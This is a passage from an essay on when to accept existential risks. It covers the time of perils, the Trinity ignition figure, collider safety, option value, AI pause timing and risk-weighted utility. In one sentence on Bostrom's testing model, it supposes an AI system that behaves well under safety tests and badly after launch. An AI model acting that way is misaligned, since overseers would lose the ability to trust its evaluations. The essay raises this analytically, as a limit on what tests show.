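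In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published in December 2025, Thorstad objects to this kind of argument on the grounds that people can always name another unlikely scenario with enormous stakes. His example is a scenario in which everybody is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He would give this a probability below $10^{-100}$, and thinks nobody should plan around it. The time of perils combines several strong claims: the risk is very high today, it will fall within a few centuries to perhaps a ten-thousandth of its present level or less, and it will then stay low for a million years or more. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give the combination a probability of 1% rather than $10^{-5}$ or $10^{-15}$. In the comments, Chappell replies that the carol scenario is far less credible, and that he had used 1% to illustrate how expected value works, not to settle the probability.

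Suppose an agent is 99% sure that the risk will stay at 20% a century, and thinks there is a 1% chance of a time of perils, in which the risk falls after two centuries. If it falls to 0.1% a century, the expected future is about 10 centuries, compared with 4 if the risk were certain to stay at 20%. If it falls to one in a million, the expected future is about 6,400 centuries. But if the chance of that safer future is 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, the expected future is again only about 10 centuries. A small probability of a long future can therefore greatly increase the expected length, but not if it is as small as Thorstad thinks it might be.

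Thorstad's demand for evidence is reasonable, but the claim that the risk is a constant 20% a century is also strong. Someone who doubts that the risk will fall steeply may also doubt that it is so high today. If it is 0.1% a century and stays there, the future is worth 999 centuries even if there is no time of perils. An agent who gives this a 10% probability, and otherwise accepts the pessimist's figures, should expect a future worth about 100 centuries.

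### Which futures the catastrophe would destroy

The length of the future depends on the risk, so an agent can't safely estimate the two separately and multiply the results. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) shows how large the error can be, using a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing the risk from engineered diseases by 1%. One published estimate, which assumes that humanity will otherwise last a million years, puts the cost at $18 to $50 per year of life saved. If other dangers bring the total risk to 20% a century, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000, because one of them would probably wipe out humanity before the million years had passed.

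He makes a similar point about Bostrom's billion years on Earth. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving that long, the average risk must stay below about 2 in a million per century.

In *Which World Gets Saved*, the economist Philip Trammell generalizes the problem. Nobody knows whether human nature will allow people to become steadily more peaceful or lead them to keep fighting terrible wars. If people are more violent, a nuclear war is more likely to end humanity, and the future would also be worse if humanity survived. An asteroid strike is equally likely in either case. On average, preventing a nuclear war would therefore save a worse future than preventing an asteroid strike would.

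Suppose the two cases are equally likely. The peaceful future is worth 100 and has a 0.1% risk of ending in war, and the violent future is worth 10 and has a 20% risk. The average risk is about 10% and the average value is 55, so an asteroid with a 10% chance of ending either future would cause an expected loss of about 5.5. The expected loss from war is only 0.5 × 0.1% × 100 + 0.5 × 20% × 10, or 1.05. If the violent future were worth −20, and so worse than extinction, preventing war would do harm on average.

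The same reasoning applies to a high-risk option. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of each possible state of the world, $p_i$ the risk of the gamble in that state, and $V_i$ the value of the future there if the agent gambles and humanity survives. The risk to compare with the break-even risk is

$$p^* = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i\,p_i\,V_i}{\sum_i \pi_i\,V_i}$$

This average gives more weight to states of the world with better futures. Imagine that society is equally likely to be careful or careless. A new technology has a 1% chance of destroying a careful society, which would otherwise last a million years, and a 50% chance of destroying a careless one, which would otherwise last only 1,000 years. The plain average risk is 25.5%, but $p^*$ is about 1%, because nearly all of the expected future years are in the careful case. If the two risks were swapped, $p^*$ would be about 50%.

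Commenters on Trammell's essay question how much anyone can learn from his example. One person starting a nuclear war would be weak evidence about how people will behave in ten thousand years, since behaviour depends on circumstances and differs between individuals. Also, many catastrophes would be accidents, and Trammell agrees that preventing accidental wars may not favour violent worlds. Another commenter often uses this kind of reasoning but isn't sure it has ever led to a useful conclusion. These doubts concern the estimates, but an agent who has reason to think that the risk and the value of the future are correlated still has to average over them jointly.

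### The atmospheric-ignition question

The probability that the gamble itself causes a catastrophe can be just as hard to estimate. For the Trinity bomb test of July 1945, for example, the often-repeated figure of 3 in a million comes from a very weak source.

*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, by the journalist John Horgan, includes an interview in which Bethe described how the worry began. In 1942, a small group of physicists was discussing nuclear weapons at Berkeley when Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon lead the laboratory at Los Alamos, told his superior, Arthur Compton, about the possibility. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could fuse and found the danger incredibly unlikely. Emil Konopinski later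 made more detailed calculations at Los Alamos.

In August 1946, a year after the test, Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued in a report on igniting the atmosphere that burning air would cool faster than the reaction could spread, even on assumptions that made fusion easier than anyone expected. But they allowed for a distant possibility of the air burning in some less simple way. Because their argument was complex and had little experimental support, they considered further work highly desirable. Teller had told Fermi in 1945 that the first test carried more risk than later ones would, because the physicists had to reason further beyond what they knew.

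The number came from Compton, or at least from an interview he gave the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959. She quoted him as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. According to Horgan, Buck reported that Compton approved the test after calculating the odds at slightly less than one in three million. The more familiar version is three in a million, which is nine times higher. In that version, the number is the limit above which Compton would have stopped the project, and the calculations put the chance slightly below it.

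The figure is more plausible as a limit than as a measured risk. The 1946 report compares how fast burning air would gain and lose energy, but doesn't turn the result into a probability. Bethe insisted that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was no chance at all of igniting the atmosphere. He also told Horgan that Compton had never seen his calculations.

Physicists can estimate the chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, but they can't use physics to set the limit on how high a chance is acceptable. In *Oppenheimer's Nuclear Value Judgment Wasn't the First*, a Hastings Center essay on the film *Oppenheimer*, the ethicist Jonathan Moreno recalls a 1953 argument by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Rudner held that scientists can accept a hypothesis only when the evidence is strong enough given the harm they would do if they were wrong. His example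 was the first nuclear reactor, which the Manhattan Project built in Chicago in 1942. Evidence that is strong enough to publish a paper might not be strong enough to start a reactor in a city.

If 3 in a million was the highest risk Compton would accept, then he thought defeat would destroy at most about three millionths as much value as a catastrophe would. That fits his remark about the Nazis if he expected their rule to end and the future to be long, but not if he expected them to rule permanently, because even a small permanent loss would justify a much higher risk.

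### The safety of particle colliders

Physicists have had to answer similar fears about particle colliders, machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reviews the safety arguments for two of them, the RHIC at Brookhaven in the United States and the LHC at CERN near Geneva. Critics feared that a collision might create a black hole, or a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more strange matter. They also feared it might trigger the collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything.

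The main reply to worries about colliders is that similar collisions already happen in nature. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, constantly strike the Earth, the Moon and the stars, often with more energy than any collider can produce, and these bodies are still here. The safety case for Trinity depended much more on theory, because nobody knew of a natural explosion of the same kind in air.

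The cosmic-ray argument has gaps, however. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies off fast and may pass through matter harmlessly. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so the debris may move slowly enough to stay and do damage. A 1999 analysis for the RHIC addressed this problem using collisions in open space, whose products would eventually end up inside stars. It put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

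Max Tegmark and Bostrom found another gap in the safety argument in 2005. Even if such disasters were common, any observers would live on a planet that had happened to escape them, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. They corrected for this by considering when planets like the Earth form, and put the risk below one in a trillion a year. This result was reassuring, but the RHIC had already been running for five years, and the argument used to justify its safety was flawed.

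In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three arguments that black holes made at the LHC wouldn't destroy the Earth, so a mistake in one would still leave the other two. Several physical theories imply that tiny black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then have produced charged ones that stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth has survived. If they were both stable and neutral, any that could swallow the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

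At a conference in Oxford, Mangano mentioned probabilities below $10^{-40}$, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Nobody should be that confident in a chain of human reasoning. If there were one chance in a trillion that the reasoning was wrong, and one chance in a trillion of disaster if it was, the total risk would still be $10^{-24}$, ten million billion times higher than $10^{-40}$.

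### Correcting for a flawed argument

Ord and colleagues turn this point into a formula. A safety calculation gives a risk $c$ that is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a probability $w$ of being wrong, and the risk would then be $d$, the full risk is

$$(1-w)\,c + w\,d$$

Suppose somebody had calculated the risk of the Trinity test at 3 in a million. Suppose also that the argument had a 1% chance of being flawed, and that the test would have a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere if it was. The true risk is then

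$$0.000003 \times 0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.01 \approx 0.000103$$

or about 1 in 10,000. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so improving the calculated figure from 3 in a million to 3 in a billion would hardly help.

This correction can change the decision. At a risk of 3 in a million, avoiding 30 wholly lost years justified the gamble if the future would last up to 10 million years. At a risk of 1 in 10,000, that limit is about 290,000 years. If the gamble instead avoided a longer war with Japan that would have reduced the world's utility by half a year's worth, the limit falls from 167,000 years to about 5,000.

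Ord and colleagues look at several kinds of evidence about how often arguments are flawed. One study estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of cases, although lives depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. An argument's calculations may be wrong, its model may omit something important, or the theory behind it may be mistaken. The RHIC analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each one would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

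Nuclear physicists have made such mistakes with lives at stake. In 1954, American scientists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of 4 to 8 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million because the designers, though they understood the basic theory, had left reactions involving one form of lithium out of their model. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

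The chance of catastrophe if the argument fails is even harder to estimate, and the answer depends on it just as much. For a calculated risk of 3 in a million, the corrected risk per million is:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | 0.01% risk if flawed | 1% risk if flawed | 10% risk if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.1 | 13 | 103 |
| 1% | 4.0 | 103 | 1,003 |
| 10% | 13 | 1,003 | 10,003 |

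Even if the physicists had made an error about nitrogen, the atmosphere would probably have been safe. By the end of the war, they had learned that an atomic bomb could not easily ignite even liquid deuterium, a form of hydrogen that fuses much more readily than air. A 1% chance of ignition if they had made an error may therefore be too high, and the 1-in-10,000 figure is an illustration, not an estimate of the risk they faced.

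Ord and colleagues calculate that if people would tolerate no more than 1,000 expected deaths from the Large Hadron Collider, out of a population of 6.5 billion, the risk of disaster has to stay below 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had yet justified so low a figure, and that the safety report should not settle the question.

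The objection that the true risk could just as easily be lower than estimated holds for a middling estimate, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. Another objection is that the formula would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems equally likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out. Their own argument might also be wrong. But if correcting a report's figure would raise it from one in a billion to one in a million, even a 10% chance that the correction is sound raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million.

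The best remedy for a possible flaw in an argument is a second argument that doesn't share its weaknesses. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000. If the risk of catastrophe is 1% when both are flawed, the possibility of error adds only one in a million to the total risk. But if both arguments depend on the same theory, and that theory has a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the chance that both fail is at least 0.5%, so the second argument removes at most half of the danger. An agent who can wait may be able to look for an independent argument before acting.

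The correction matters much less when the estimated risk is already high. If an argument puts the risk of a new technology at 10%, a 1% chance that the argument is flawed can only move the estimate to somewhere between 9.9% and 10.9%. When agents openly accept a high existential risk, the horizon and the permanence of the loss usually matter more. The correction matters most when somebody claims that an option, including refusal, is almost perfectly safe. Suppose an argument puts the risk of refusing a 10% gamble at one in a million, but there is a one-in-five chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is actually 50%. Refusing is then about as dangerous as the gamble.

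## Whether to wait for more information

An agent who doesn't know how dangerous a gamble is can sometimes find out by waiting. Economists have studied this kind of waiting since the 1970s, at first for decisions about land and pollution, where some mistakes also can't be undone.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose a town can drain a wetland to gain farmland worth 10. If the town keeps the wetland, it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 18, with equal probability, and scientists will know which within a year. Its average value is 9, so a planner who considers only the average will drain it now. If the planner waits instead, the town can keep the wetland if it is worth 18 and drain it if it is worth 0. Ignoring any loss from the delay, waiting is worth (18 + 10)/2 = 14 on average.

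In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) began by criticising studies of pollution for treating uncertain damage as certain. They showed, as Claude Henry did separately that year, that this mistake favours irreversible development. A planner who ignores what people will learn later always undervalues preservation. Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it matters even to planners who don't mind risk.

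*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) measures option value by comparing what new information is worth after each choice. If the town keeps the wetland for now, the news is worth 4, measured against the 10 the planner would gain by draining the wetland next year without it. If the town drains the wetland at once, the news is worth nothing, because the town can't restore the wetland. The option value is the difference, 4.

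### A gamble with an unknown risk

The same reasoning applies to an existential gamble. Suppose the future is worth 1 if the agent permanently refuses and 2 if the gamble succeeds, so the break-even risk is 50%. The risk is equally likely to be 1% or 80%, which averages 40.5%. Accepting now is worth 0.595 × 2, or 1.19, so an agent who considers only the average risk should accept.

If the agent can learn the true risk first, they will accept at 1% and refuse at 80%. Learning first is worth

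$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 0.99\times 2+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 1 = 1.49$$

The whole gain of 0.30 comes from not taking the gamble in the dangerous case.

Learning first gives an agent who would otherwise accept at once a chance to avoid a disaster, but it also helps an agent who is inclined to refuse. If the probability that the risk is only 1% were 30% instead of 50%, acting now would be worth 0.87, which is worse than refusing permanently, but learning first would be worth 1.29. An agent who refused permanently would lose the chance to accept after learning that the risk is low.

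Real evidence is rarely so clear. Suppose the agent returns to even odds and runs a single test that gives the right answer with some fixed probability. If the offer might expire during the wait, leaving the agent with a value of 1, the results are:

| Chance that the test is right | Value of waiting if the offer stays open | Wait unless the chance of expiry exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.19 | 0% |
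| 70% | 1.25 | 25% |
| 80% | 1.33 | 43% |
| 90% | 1.41 | 54% |
| 100% | 1.49 | 61% |

The 60% test provides some evidence, but it is worthless here because the agent would accept whatever the result. Even after a bad result, the estimated risk is 48%, just below the break-even risk. In this example, a test has to be right more than about 62% of the time to change the decision. An agent who wants to wait should therefore be able to name a possible finding that would lead them to accept and another that would lead them to refuse.

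### When learning favours committing early

The prospect of learning more can be a reason to make an irreversible choice now. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an asteroid will hit a city in ten years and do 100 units of damage. Only a special rocket could deflect it. Building the rocket has to start now and costs 10, which can't be recovered, and launching it costs another 30. If nobody will know where the asteroid is heading until it arrives, the rocket isn't worth building, because spending 40 would prevent an expected loss of only 20. If astronomers will know in time, the city can pay for a launch only if it needs one. The expected cost is then 10 + 0.2 × 30, or 16, which is less than the expected loss of 20, so the city should build the rocket.

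Larry Epstein gave a condition in 1980 that distinguishes the two kinds of case. Let $x$ be the size of an irreversible commitment today, $\pi$ what people will believe when they choose again, and $J(x,\pi)$ the best result they can then expect. The condition concerns $\partial J/\partial x$, the benefit of committing slightly more today. If this benefit is lower on average when people will end up at one of two extreme beliefs than when they will stay at the belief in between, better information favours a smaller commitment, as with the wetland. If it is higher on average at the extremes, better information favours a larger one, as with the rocket. When neither holds consistently, better information could favour either a smaller or a larger commitment.

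The agent has to ask which choice will leave it more useful responses to what it later learns, and sometimes doing nothing leaves fewer. Fisher and Hanemann study a lake that pollution may damage beyond recovery, a case where option value favours acting early. If the authorities control the pollution and then learn that the lake was in no danger, they can allow the pollution again. If they wait and the fish disappear, cleaning the water later may not bring the fish back, because another species may have taken their place.

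Many governments have adopted a version of this idea. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) trace the precautionary principle to international agreements such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify delaying measures against serious and irreversible damage. They also argue that existing theory gave too little guidance on how to manage a danger while still learning about it. The principle helps when only one option is irreversible, but not when accepting a risk could destroy humanity and refusing it could cause an equally permanent loss.

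### What can go wrong during a wait

Waiting can fail because the chance to act lapses, another disaster strikes first, or the wait becomes a permanent refusal. These failures are especially serious when the gamble is existential.

The last column of the table covers the case where the offer expires. A perfect test is worth waiting for unless the chance of this exceeds about 61%. Offers can expire because a rival acts, a treaty collapses or the necessary skills disappear. Doubt about future rules may also discourage the work that would keep an option available. In a paper on how fast society should adopt AI, Joshua Gans (2024) cites a finding that patents on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law.

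The second danger depends on whether a successful gamble would have ended the background risk. Suppose it would, and let $h$ be the chance that another disaster destroys humanity during the wait. The agent loses by waiting only if the gamble turns out to be safe, since they would have refused it otherwise. Waiting is then worth $0.99(1-h)+0.5$, which is better than 1.19 as long as $h$ is below about 30%. The agent could therefore wait up to 36 years if the background risk is 1% a year, or about 360 years if it is 0.1%. At Bostrom's death rate of 2.5% a year, an agent who counts only people now alive could wait about 14 years.

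The third danger is that people never accept the option, even after learning that it is safe. For the agent this is as bad as an expired offer, so the 61% limit applies again. If a pause had a 2% chance each year of becoming permanent, the cumulative chance would reach that limit after 47 years.

Bostrom suggests two ways in which a temporary pause on superintelligence could last forever without anyone intending it. First, people might repeatedly set a launch date and then decide against launching when it arrives, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but hesitates at the edge. Ordinary discounting could explain the swimmer's hesitation only with a discount rate of around 50% a minute. Second, the pause could last forever without such inconsistency if the people in charge are always fairly young and healthy. Each generation of them may sensibly prefer to wait a few decades,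 and then hand the decision to successors who feel the same. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about it if one actor or an international body controls the timing.

He lists fourteen ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could go wrong, and the last is permanent delay. Several of the others would waste the time gained by waiting. If a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when there would be more to learn. Badly designed rules may fill researchers' time with paperwork. If campaigners demand a pause, nobody listens and no catastrophe follows, people will take their next warning less seriously.

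Other items on the list would make the eventual gamble more dangerous. Calls for a pause may convince governments that the technology is worth racing for. Countries that sign a treaty may cheat, or accuse each other of cheating. A recession could make people see politics as a fight over a fixed amount of wealth. Some campaigners might turn violent, and AI companies might unite to play down the risks and push safety researchers aside. People would also be exposed for longer to harmful uses of existing AI systems.

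Bostrom gives no probabilities for these. They are reasons to design a pause carefully, but an agent would need estimates before treating them as reasons not to pause.

A different failure occurs when people ignore bad news. Let $d$ be the chance that the agent, or whoever is in charge by then, accepts the gamble even after learning that the risk is 80%. Let $e$ be the chance that they can't or won't accept it after learning that the risk is 1%. Waiting is then worth

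$$1.49-0.49e-0.30d$$

If waiting has a 40% chance of ending in unnecessary refusal and a 50% chance of ending in a reckless launch, it is worth only 1.14, which is less than acting immediately. If only one of these risks were present, waiting would be better than acting immediately.

Some people who worry about permanent mistakes propose waiting nearly as long as possible before doing anything that is hard to undo. They apply this rule to creating a single world power that could forbid dangerous gambles. If the only other danger were one gamble a century with a 3-in-a-million risk, delaying such a government for 1,000 years would carry just a 0.003% chance of extinction, and the rule would be very sensible. But at a background risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would have only a 37% chance of surviving the same delay. The rule also applies to a final refusal, which can be as hard to undo as an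 acceptance, so an agent whose offer is about to expire can't use it to decide.

### A policy instead of a date

Bostrom's basic timing formula assumes that people know how dangerous a launch would be at each moment. He also built a model in which they don't know and have to rely on safety tests.

When a superintelligent system first becomes available, the risk of catastrophe is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, and people consider each equally likely. Researchers then make the system safer, quickly at first and more slowly later. They test it after each 20% relative reduction in risk. A system with a risk of $r$ fails the test with probability $r$, and people use Bayes' rule to update their beliefs after each result.

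By the time of the first test, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40%. People should then lower their estimate to about 24% if the system passes, or raise it to about 64% if it fails. A test like this can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but it is much worse at distinguishing between moderate risks. Someone who thinks a risk is equally likely to be 10% or 20% would need to see about 20 passes in a row to become ten times as confident in 10% as in 20%.

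Without tests, people can do no better than choose a launch date in advance. If they can run tests, they need a policy that specifies whether to launch or wait for each combination of date and test results. Bostrom finds the best policy by working backwards from the latest possible decision. In the first of his eight scenarios, the best fixed wait is 3.9 years. The average wait with tests would be 1.4 years if the system's true initial risk were 1%, and 8.9 years if it were 99%.

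Bostrom compares the two approaches in all eight scenarios, counting the wait from the moment the system exists:

| Years until the system exists | Yearly fall in risk before then | Average wait without tests | Average wait with tests | Risk at launch without tests | Risk at launch with tests | Gain in expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – (5% in a later phase) | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
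| 0 | – (10% in a later phase) | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
| 10 | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

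Testing raises expected utility in every scenario. It shortens the average wait in half of the scenarios and lengthens it in the other half. In two scenarios it also slightly raises the average risk at launch, because the time people save makes up for the added risk.

The gains are small, at most 3.6%, whereas perfect information raised the value of the two-stage gamble by a quarter. Bostrom attributes this partly to his tests being insensitive and infrequent, with only two in the first 15 months of his scenarios. He adds that real tests might show researchers what to fix, which the model leaves out. But the model also assumes that dangerous systems fail tests in proportion to their risk. If a system could behave well under test and badly after launch, passing a series of tests would be much weaker evidence of safety than the model's use of Bayes' rule implies.

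The launch risks in the table are appropriate for people now alive who discount the future at 3% a year. An agent who gave weight to later generations would demand better test results before launching.

### Adopting a technology one step at a time

Adopting a new technology doesn't always require a single decision for the whole world. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study an economy whose sectors can switch at different times to a new, faster-growing technology. The technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an event they call a disaster. If it does, some sectors already using it will be unable to switch back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove AI chatbots even after discovering that the chatbots harm learning.

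At the start, people give a probability $\mu$ to the possibility that a disaster is coming. If it is, it arrives at a rate $\lambda$ per year. As long as nothing happens, $\mu$ falls:

$$\dot{\mu}=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In the main example, $\mu$ starts at 20% and a disaster, if there is one, takes 20 years on average to appear. After 20 years without a disaster, people should lower $\mu$ to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

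Let $Q_O$ and $Q_N$ be the output of a sector under the old and new technologies, $g_O$ and $g_N$ their growth rates, and $\rho$ the discount rate. Let $\eta$ be the chance that a sector can't switch back, and $\delta$ the yearly damage from a disaster as a multiple of the sector's output. If $\delta$ is at least 1, the sector should adopt the new technology when

$$Q_N-Q_O>\mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O}+\frac{(\delta-1)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

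The left-hand side is this year's gain from switching. The right-hand side is the chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector, multiplied by everything the sector would then lose. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt first, and those where it would do more should follow as $\mu$ falls.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the new technology would be trapped, and that damages range from one to five times a sector's output. If the old technology grows at 2% a year and the new one at 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60.

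A technology that improves faster can spread more slowly, for two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, so a trapped sector loses more. Faster growth also moves more of the benefit into the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little. Adoption still starts earlier when growth is faster. By the formula, the first sectors should switch after about 9 years at 3.8% growth and after 18 years at 2.6%, since the two technologies begin equally good and the faster one pulls ahead sooner. Faster growth delays only the later stages, when the sectors with the most dangerous uses would be joining. If even the worst damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth speeds up adoption throughout.

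Private firms will adopt a new technology too early if they pay for only part of the damage, and the firms that hurry most may be in the most dangerous sectors. A tax on use can slow all of them down, but it can't change the order in which they adopt unless the rate differs by sector. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore also suggest banning only the most harmful uses until the risk has fallen.

This supports gradual adoption of technologies that can do lasting but limited harm, but it is harder to apply to extinction. After a disaster in the model, the economy still works and half of the sectors can return to the old technology. If none could ($\eta = 1$), full adoption at the slower growth rate would take about ten years longer. An extinction risk would also make the sectors depend on each other, since a disaster in one could end output in all the others. Adopting a technology in a tenth of the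 economy limits the danger only if a catastrophe that starts there can't spread.

### What people can learn without taking the risk

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, evidence about a disaster arrives at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. They defend this simplification by arguing that people can often recognise misuse before a technology is widespread. But if people can discover the danger only by using the technology, the agent learns nothing by waiting and loses the main benefit of delay.

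Trying the gamble is no substitute for learning about the risk first, although surviving it would be informative. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 80%, anyone who survives one attempt can be 83% sure that it was 1%, but the attempt has a 40.5% chance of killing everyone. Repeated trials are even less practical for small risks, because humanity would have to survive an independent yearly gamble for about a million years to show with 95% confidence that its risk is below 3 in a million.

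People also can't look up how often such events have happened. *Global Environmental Risks* (1998) contrasts global climate change with ordinary illness. Doctors can estimate a health risk from the records of many patients, but there is only one global climate, so nobody can observe enough cases to measure how often a disaster occurs.

People can still study the parts of a danger separately, as physicists did with nitrogen fusion before the Trinity test, or look for similar events in nature, such as the cosmic-ray collisions cited in the debate over collider safety. Fisher and Hanemann suggest watching for early signs, such as changes in a lake's algae that come before changes in its fish. All of these methods need a theory that connects the observations to the catastrophe, and that theory may be wrong.

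Another option is to run small experiments. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends them over a pause in AI development, so that people can find harms while they can still limit the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman also see a case for trying a technology in a few sectors if people learn about its dangers by using it.

An experiment can be worthwhile even if it carries some existential risk. In the two-stage example, suppose a trial would reveal the true risk and could cause a catastrophe only if the full gamble is the dangerous kind. Running the trial first is better than acting at once if the trial's risk in the dangerous case is below 60%, and better than refusing for good if that risk is below 98%. These limits are high because the example makes success extremely valuable, and they fall to zero if the agent can get the same information safely.

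The trial also has to be large enough to reveal the danger. If an explosion ignites the atmosphere only above a certain size, any number of smaller explosions will look harmless. A lake can be polluted beyond recovery before its fish begin to disappear, so an authority that waits for visible damage may discover the danger too late to save the lake.

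## Whether expected utility should decide when ruin is possible

After waiting and learning as much as possible, an agent still has to choose. So far, the agent has chosen the option with the highest expected utility. Some philosophers think a rational agent may instead give extra weight to bad outcomes, or may need a different rule when nobody can estimate the probabilities. These rules can change how much existential risk is worth accepting, and sometimes they favor accepting more.

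### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) describes a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species she sees. At one nature reserve she is sure to see 49. At another she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Expected utility favours the second reserve, by 50 to 49, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first. Diminishing utility can't explain this, because every new species adds the same amount of utility.

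The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility permits her choice. List the possible utilities of an option from the worst, $u_1$, to the best, $u_n$. Start with the worst and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function $r$ of the probability of doing at least that well:

$$REU = u_1 + \sum_{j=2}^{n} r\big(P(U \ge u_j)\big)\,(u_j - u_{j-1})$$

The function rises from $r(0)=0$ to $r(1)=1$. If $r(x)=x$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(x)=x^2$, a 50% chance of an improvement counts for only 25%. The second reserve is worth 0 + 0.25 × 100 = 25, so the birdwatcher should prefer a guaranteed 49 birds.

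Part of the theory's appeal is that it fits choices people make. Many people prefer a certain million dollars to a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing, and also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Maximising expected utility rules out having both preferences, whatever utilities the prizes have, but a risk-averse $r$ can allow both.

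For a high-risk option that ends either in extinction, worth 0, or in a future worth $V_R$, the risk-weighted value is $r(1-p)V_R$. With $r(x)=x^k$, the break-even risk becomes

$$1-\left(\frac{V_S}{V_R}\right)^{1/k}$$

A higher $k$ means more aversion to risk:

| Gain in the value of the future | $k=1$ (expected utility) | $k=1.5$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99% | 0.66% | 0.50% |
| Doubled | 50% | 37% | 29% |
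| A hundred times as good | 99% | 95% | 90% |

Risk aversion of this kind therefore lowers the limits but does not rule out high risks. Mogensen (2022) reports in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that Buchak thinks it reasonable to care about the worse half of the outcomes up to about five times as much as the better half. That corresponds to a $k$ of about 2.6, at which doubling the value of the future still justifies a 24% risk of extinction.

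Other rules go further, such as choosing the option with the best worst case or the one with the lowest chance of any disaster. To compare them, suppose an agent faces two choices. The first is between a safe future worth 100 and a 40% risk of extinction with a future worth 200 otherwise. In the second, one option carries a 20% risk of extinction and otherwise leads to a future worth 100, while the other carries a 10% risk of a long, miserable future worth −100 and otherwise leads to one worth 101.

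| Rule | Safety, or 40% risk of extinction? | 20% risk of extinction, or 10% risk of misery? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest expected utility | Risk extinction (120 to 100) | Risk misery (80.9 to 80) |
| Highest risk-weighted utility, with $k=2$ | Choose safety (100 to 72) | Risk extinction (64 to 62.8) |
| Best worst case | Choose safety | Risk extinction |
| Lowest chance of disaster | Choose safety | Risk misery |

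Risk aversion protects against the worst outcome, which may not be extinction. Permanent misery is also an existential catastrophe, so in the second choice the risk-averse agent takes twice as much existential risk as one who maximises expected utility.

### When risk aversion favours extinction

Pettigrew applies this to a donor choosing between two charities. One reduces the risk of human extinction, and the other works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity. In his model, humanity has a 1% chance of dying out within a century. It has one chance in 100,000 of a long happy future, in which ten billion people at a time live wonderful lives for a billion years. It also has one chance in 10 million of a long miserable future that is exactly as bad as the happy one is good. Otherwise the future is mediocre, or happy but short.

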